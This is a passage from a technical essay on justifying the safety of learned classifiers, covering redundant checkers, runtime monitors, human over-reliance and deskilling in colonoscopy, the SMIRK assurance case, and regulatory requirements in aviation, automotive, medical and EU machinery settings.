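probability of system failure ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

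With 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that comes from C, and improving either channel would not reduce that half. British assessors commonly reject any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, partly because of such residual doubts.

The same calculation could support a learned classifier. Suppose a camera-based detector at a level crossing misses 1% of obstacles, and a laser scanner with a fixed rule stops trains whenever anything solid stands in the crossing. If assessors see a 1% chance that the scanner's design has a flaw, the bound on the pair's chance of missing an obstacle is about 1.1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for the classifier alone. This bound is a degree of belief, though, not a miss rate that the railway would observe. If the scanner is perfect, the pair misses obstacles only through common causes, but if it has a flaw, the pair might miss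 as many as one in 100 for as long as the crossing operates.

This argument does not help when both channels are learned classifiers. If channel B has missed even one danger in testing, it is certainly imperfect, so P(B is imperfect) is 1 and the bound is no better than channel A's own failure probability.

Littlewood and Rushby calculate the harm from false alarms separately for each channel and add it to the risk from misses. At a crossing where drifting rubbish regularly triggers the scanner, the harm from false alarms could determine whether a second channel is justified.

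### Checkers, and what they need to measure

In another arrangement, the simple component checks the output of the complex one. Salako and Muhammad describe a self-driving car with a "doer", a "checker" and a "fallback". The doer is the mostly learned software that detects objects and plans a path. The checker accepts or rejects the plan, and if it rejects the plan, the car can switch to the fallback, such as a controlled stop.

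A checker can be very simple. A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop. If the nearest object in its path is 15 metres away, a short program can reject any plan that doesn't brake, and engineers may be able to prove that it applies this rule correctly at every speed and distance.

The proof does not cover an object missing from the list. In the design from Salako and Muhammad, the monitor's inputs include the objects the car is already tracking. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the checker receives no distance to that pedestrian and allows the plan. Such a checker limits the damage from bad planning but not from misses.

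To catch a miss, the checker needs its own way of finding out about the danger. This is possible when the dangerous condition can be measured by other means. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, consider an unmanned aircraft that taxis along the centre line of a runway. A neural network estimates the distance to the line from camera images, and the aircraft must stay within 5 metres of it. Satellite positioning gives the actual distance, so the safety measure is

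actual distance from the line − 5 metres

and a value of zero or more means a violation. A conventional program could check this without looking at a single image. Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres off the line and drifting away at half a metre per second. The program can calculate that it has four seconds left.

Sharifi and colleagues make the forecast with learned models, which also use the network's recent outputs and conditions such as the weather. Their monitor uses the worse end of the predicted range and warns the system early enough for it to stop or switch to a simpler component. The monitor may well give better warnings than a straight-line calculation, but it is also learned, so someone has to measure how many violations it misses.

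No satellite can detect that a person has just stepped onto the runway. A checker for that danger has the same problem as a safety cage, because it must recognise people itself unless engineers can substitute something easier to measure. If they can't, the second channel is another fallible detector, and its benefit again depends on how strongly its misses correlate with those of the first.

Littlewood and Rushby also argue that monitors should check conditions that matter for the whole system, because critical software usually follows its detailed requirements and the fault is often in the requirements themselves. On the A340, such a monitor would have checked whether each tank held enough fuel, regardless of what the fuel computers reported about their own health.

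### A human who has to notice the silence

When a classifier misses a danger, the driver has to notice it without an alarm instead of just responding to one. Often the driver has long been used to the classifier detecting dangers first.

A driver who waits to see whether the machine will brake can run out of time to stop. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop, so it can just avoid an obstacle 30 metres away if braking starts immediately. If the driver waits one second, only 10 metres are left, and the car hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s. The driver's ordinary reaction time adds to this delay.

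A good classifier also gives the human almost no practice at catching its misses. Suppose ten people a year are on the track ahead of trains and the classifier misses 1% of them. The drivers then face one missed person every ten years. If twenty drivers share the work equally, each can expect one in 200 years. The line's accident records would contain too few cases to measure how well the drivers catch these misses, and a driver who has watched an empty track for years behind a reliable machine is probably not watching it very closely.

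Whether the human and the classifier together beat the human alone depends on three numbers. Let s be the share of dangers that the classifier detects, d the share of correct alarms that the human wrongly dismisses, and m the share of dangers that the human overlooks when the classifier is silent. Then

share of dangers that nobody acts on = s × d + (1 − s) × m

Take a driver who misses 20% of dangers when working alone and would dismiss 5% of correct alarms.

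| Classifier detects | Driver stays as attentive (m = 20%) | Driver relies on the silence (m = 60%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of dangers | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| 30% of dangers | 15.5% | 43.5% |

The driver and the better classifier together do better than the driver alone, even if the driver stops looking altogether (14.5%). With the weaker classifier, the benefit disappears once m exceeds about 26%. Over-reliance is therefore most dangerous when a classifier is good enough for people to trust but misses many dangers.

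The value of m can rise even if the driver is as careful as ever, because fog that hides a person from the classifier may hide that person from the driver too.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when endoscopists who regularly use such a tool work without it.

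Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, and the tool was active only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

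| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI, before the introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after the introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, then for every 100 patients in whom the endoscopists would have found adenomas before, they now found them in about 79. The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, a commentary published with the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

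But nobody had randomly assigned patients to the earlier or later period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skill within three months, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

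Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest, so part of the fall there could be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

The third row of the table gives the critics some support. If the endoscopists had lost only their ability to work without AI, their later examinations with AI should have been at least as good as those before AI was introduced. Instead, they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients, although that difference could be chance. Tiredness or a change in the patients would lower the later figures both with and without AI, but so would a loss of attention that the tool only partly made up for. The data can't separate these explanations.

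It's also unclear how much harm the fall did. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same at 0.06 per examination, but too few were found to rule out a fall of almost half.

The study is therefore a reason to look for deskilling, but it does not prove that deskilling occurred. Budzyń and colleagues call for a randomised crossover trial, in which each endoscopist works for one period with regular AI use and another without it. Such a trial would be much more convincing. Some endoscopists elsewhere have maintained their detection rates over longer use of such tools.

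### Better together or worse?

Most of the evidence from medicine suggests that AI helps clinicians while it is switched on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, and in the MASAI trial radiologists found more cancers with AI support.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the colonoscopy trials may exaggerate how much AI improves detection. The endoscopists in the comparison groups often used AI on other days, and if this made them worse without it, AI would look better by comparison. The choice of baseline changes the result in Budzyń and colleagues' own study, where detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before the centres had the tool.

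They also cite two experiments that point the other way. In one, endoscopists moved their eyes less when a polyp detector was running, which suggests they searched less thoroughly. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected significantly less when they expected help from a computer. Both sets of results may be right, because a team can find more dangers overall while the human becomes worse at finding the ones the machine misses.

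Having people look before they see the classifier's output can keep its misses from making them search less carefully. Radiologists in MASAI did this, examining the images before they turned on the program's marks. Train drivers have no time to look twice. A railway could instead test them in a simulator where the warning sometimes fails to sound for a person on the track, and count how many of those people the drivers notice. Thirty missed warnings spread over many ordinary simulated journeys would give a rough value for m, though an optimistic one if the drivers expect a test. If the operator also plans to rely on the driver alone whenever the classifier is switched off, it should test some journeys without the classifier, and repeat those tests after the drivers have worked with it for a year or two.

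## What do standards and regulators require as justification?

A developer who has measured a classifier's miss rate and tested its safeguards still has to convince an assessor or regulator that the results are good enough. The usual way is an assurance case (also called a safety case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Building an assurance case

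An assurance case starts with a broad claim, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians reliably enough on country roads". The developer splits it into narrower claims until a test result, a review or a proof can support each one directly. The case also records the conditions under which each claim holds, the assumptions behind it, and why the developer considers the evidence sufficient.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, adapts this to learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each with its own argument and evidence. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed all six stages for SMIRK, a program that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians, and published the complete case with the program and its data.

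| Stage | What the developer does | What the SMIRK team did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scope | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | Gave the component two hazards to control: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Wrote six performance and four robustness requirements, which reviewers from the partner organisations inspected |
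| 3. Data | States what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and creates three separate data sets | Simulated eight human figures and five simple shapes, and put no figure or shape in more than one set |
| 4. Learning | Trains the model and tests it on the second data set | Trained a standard object detector and tested it on 139,526 images |
| 5. Verification | Has independent testers check every requirement on data the developers have never seen | Gave 208,884 new images to engineers from a different company |
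| 6. Deployment | Puts the model into the system, tests the whole, and records the errors to expect | Ran 38 scripted traffic scenarios, then variants with slightly altered distances and speeds |

Developers may have to go through the stages several times. If verification shows that the model misses people in low light, for example, they may need to collect more data or change a requirement.

The whole argument depends on the assumption in stage 1 that the learned component has been given the right requirements. Hawkins and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to the wider safety process, where it might come from an existing system's performance, a standard or the views of experts and users. A developer can therefore complete all six stages with far too lenient a limit on misses.

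### SMIRK's requirements and results

SMIRK checks the camera image when radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds. One neural network decides whether the object is a pedestrian. A second, an autoencoder, rejects objects that don't resemble the training data. If the object passes both networks and a final check for physical plausibility, the car brakes as hard as it can.

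Borg and colleagues rated missing a pedestrian as a more severe hazard than braking needlessly, but also a more controllable one, because the driver can still brake. A driver can do almost nothing about needless braking, so the team allowed many more misses than false detections. The table gives the results of the independent verification.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
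| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The other two requirements limit position error to 50 cm and processing time to 100 milliseconds per image. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement.

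The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all images, including the few without a pedestrian. Among only the images with a pedestrian, SMIRK identifies 98.0% within 80 m and misses 3.4% within 50 m. A detection can also count as false because the box around a real person is badly placed, even though braking would be correct.

For the last row, the written requirement is stricter than the one the team tested. It allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss. The detector alone meets that limit, but SMIRK with its autoencoder does not.

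### What the SMIRK case doesn't establish

The limits have weak support. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from the AMLAS guidance, where it is an example of a requirement, and adapted other limits from earlier work on pedestrian detection. They checked that the figures were workable, but didn't derive them from a tolerable number of collisions the way Pai derived his from a limit on missed runway signs.

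SMIRK's misses also cluster. With the autoencoder, SMIRK misses about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 m. If these misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image runs would contain two or more, but the measured share is six times that. For the detector alone, the measured share is about 70 times the share expected if misses were independent.

Within 80 m, the autoencoder removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, about nine for each false detection removed. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much worse needless braking is than leaving the driver without help, and the requirements don't include a ratio for weighing the two.

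Nearly all the extra misses involved one of the three human figures in the verification images.

| Figure | Misses, detector alone | Misses with the autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or office clothes, so the autoencoder probably rejected the construction worker as unfamiliar. All the extra misses happened within 50 m. If he appears in about a third of the close images, as the scripts suggest, SMIRK misses him in about 9% of them. That is above the 7% limit, which the three figures together meet easily. (Most of the misses of the child were more than 80 m away, outside the range in the requirements.)

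Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so the system will not brake later for a person wrongly rejected in one image.

SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scripted scenarios with a pedestrian, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which had hardly slowed before impact. A test that counted only detections would record both collisions as successes. The scenarios cover combinations of conditions and are not a random sample of traffic. Even if they were, 25 detections without a miss would only support an upper limit of about 11% on the miss rate.

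Borg and colleagues are open about many other limits:

- SMIRK has only run in a simulator, and they state that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.
- It is designed for clear daytime weather on rural roads, with at most one pedestrian, who must be upright, and no other traffic.
- The simulated scenes contain almost nothing that could be mistaken for a person, apart from simple shapes such as cones and pyramids.
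- All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and more realistic ones might change the results.
- The autoencoder is unreliable at close range, so SMIRK doesn't use it within 10 metres.

They also report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The team largely removed the record of which partner contributed what, and accepts that this weakens the study. In a real product, an assessor would need to know who is responsible for each claim.

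### Requirements in four fields

Developers in different industries have different amounts of freedom to set their own limits.

| Field | Main texts | How the classifier's error limit is set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation | EASA's proposed AI rules and the draft standard ARP6983 / ED-324 | Regulators limit system failures by severity, and the developer works out the classifier's share |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | The developer sets the limit and justifies it through a prescribed process |
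| Medical devices in the US | FDA review of each device | The manufacturer fixes limits before the trial, and the FDA judges whether the results are good enough |
| Machinery and high-risk AI in the EU | Regulation 2023/1230 and the AI Act | The developer sets the limit and has to document and test it |

### Aviation

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, insists that AI must not lower safety expectations, and wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how heavily people rely on the system. Its guidance divides AI into levels. A level 1 system, such as a runway-sign warning, supports a person's decisions. A level 2 system can decide or act by itself under human oversight, and a level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention.

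EASA asks developers to define the intended function and its limits, show that the data are representative, test normal, abnormal and borderline conditions, and connect the results to the aircraft's safety assessment. It also warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. The human needs a realistic role, training and a way to override the system.

Most of this is still guidance or proposals. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper, which covers level 1 and level 2 systems, in March 2024, and a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which carry the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules. EASA expects these specifications to maintain the present level of safety. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow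 in 2026 and apply the framework to each area of aviation.

The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) have had a joint committee on machine learning since 2019. Its main standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, will cover how to develop and approve aircraft equipment with learned components. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target of 31 December 2026.

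Aviation has numerical limits on failure rates, such as the 10⁻³ per flight hour in Pai's example. But Pai notes that current guidance doesn't explain how to turn such a limit into an acceptable error rate for a learned component, or which metric to use. He expects regulators to require a link between the limit and the error rate, and his calculation for runway signs is one attempt to provide it.

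### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. As Salako and Muhammad explain, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and how well they can control it. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous and independent the development and checking must be. For software, a higher level requires stricter work but doesn't set a maximum error rate.

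A detector can also be dangerous without malfunctioning, for example when a network works as trained but misses a person in a wheelchair. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by such shortcomings, which are known as functional insufficiencies. The developer identifies situations that could trigger these hazards, changes the design where the risk is too high, and tests the known dangerous situations. The developer then searches for unknown ones and estimates how likely the car is to meet more of them. Testing ends when the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion that the developer has to set and defend.

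ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI and helps developers argue that an AI component is safe. The American standard UL 4600 also requires a safety case. According to the National Academies, evidence and reasoning must support each claim in that case.

None of these standards sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians, so a safety case could follow the required process with either SMIRK's 7% or a much stricter 0.1%. The assessor would have to ask where the number came from and whether it suits the system's role, since SMIRK only assists a driver who can also brake, and a driverless car would not have that backup.

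### Medical devices

The FDA has no general error limit for learned classifiers. Developers of a few kinds of device, such as defibrillators, can use shared performance goals, but limits are usually specific to a particular device and its use.

IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, was tested against targets set before the results were known. It was designed to give a result without a specialist reading the photographs, so patients whose disease it missed could go untreated. Its manufacturer tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States. The trial's protocol set the targets at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

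| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The FDA authorised the device in April 2018. Because the targets were fixed beforehand, the manufacturer couldn't choose easier ones after seeing the data. But the trial doesn't show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is above 85%, because the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. Showing this with a measured sensitivity of 87.2% would have taken about 900 patients with the disease, and the trial had about 200.

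The result also depends on who decides which patients have the disease, and how. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model's measured errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote. A numerical limit is therefore incomplete without a rule for how experts will establish the correct labels.

### Planned changes to a model

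Regulators also need to decide which changes to a model require a new review. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

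Suppose a manufacturer expects to retrain an eye-disease detector for a new camera. The plan could require a test on 500 new patients with the disease, a sensitivity of at least 85% with a stated level of confidence, and separate results for each type of camera. If the retrained model fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Adding detection of a second disease that the plan doesn't mention would require a new review.

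The plan depends on good tests, and each update needs testing on data from new patients. If each version only had to be nearly as good as the one before, small losses could add up, so the plan should compare every version with the original limit.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider specified in advance and that the original assessment covered don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

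### Machinery and high-risk AI in the EU

From 20 January 2027, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery will require an independent body to assess some safety components before sale, including those that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers may disagree about whether this covers a model whose parameters are fixed before sale. The regulation also requires a machine with such behaviour to stay within its defined task and range of movement. It sets no maximum miss rate for detectors, so developers need other sources of methods and targets, such as ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its planned successor, TS 22440.

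The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it has certain uses, such as being a safety component in road traffic or the electricity supply, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. They must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that they set beforehand, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify a number.

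These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, from The National Law Review, reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026.

### Can a good process replace good results?

Critics of process-based rules argue that a developer can produce every required document without showing that the product performs well enough. The SMIRK case gives them some support. It contains all 34 items that AMLAS prescribes, and reviewers formally inspected the requirements. Yet the team tested one requirement against a limit three times as lenient as the written one, and the miss rate for construction workers was much higher, which is not apparent from the overall pedestrian figures.

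Defenders of process-based rules usually argue that systematic faults, including mistakes in the requirements or the data, can't be found from numbers alone. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting acute kidney injury with impressive reported accuracy, although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men. Testing it on similar patients would give a precise accuracy figure but very little evidence about its performance for women. Reviewing the data requirements could uncover the problem before testing. Aviation already relies on process in this way for conventional software.

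That defence is convincing for conventional software, where engineers can trace each line of code to a requirement. It is weaker for a trained network, whose developers can follow every step correctly and still not know how often the network misses a person. An error rate is the most direct evidence they can get. The National Academies also doubt that traditional software checks are enough for learned components, and suggest that techniques such as monitoring in operation will need a larger role.

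Willers and others, cited by Borg and colleagues, argue that accuracy metrics can't establish safety by themselves, but also that nobody has settled how to decide when a safety case has dealt with a concern sufficiently. Assurance 2.0, an approach mentioned by Salako and Muhammad, partly addresses this by requiring developers to look explicitly for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. For SMIRK, a reviewer could have proposed as a defeater that the autoencoder might reject people whose clothes didn't appear in the training data. The team already had the images to test this, and the separate counts for each figure would have confirmed it.
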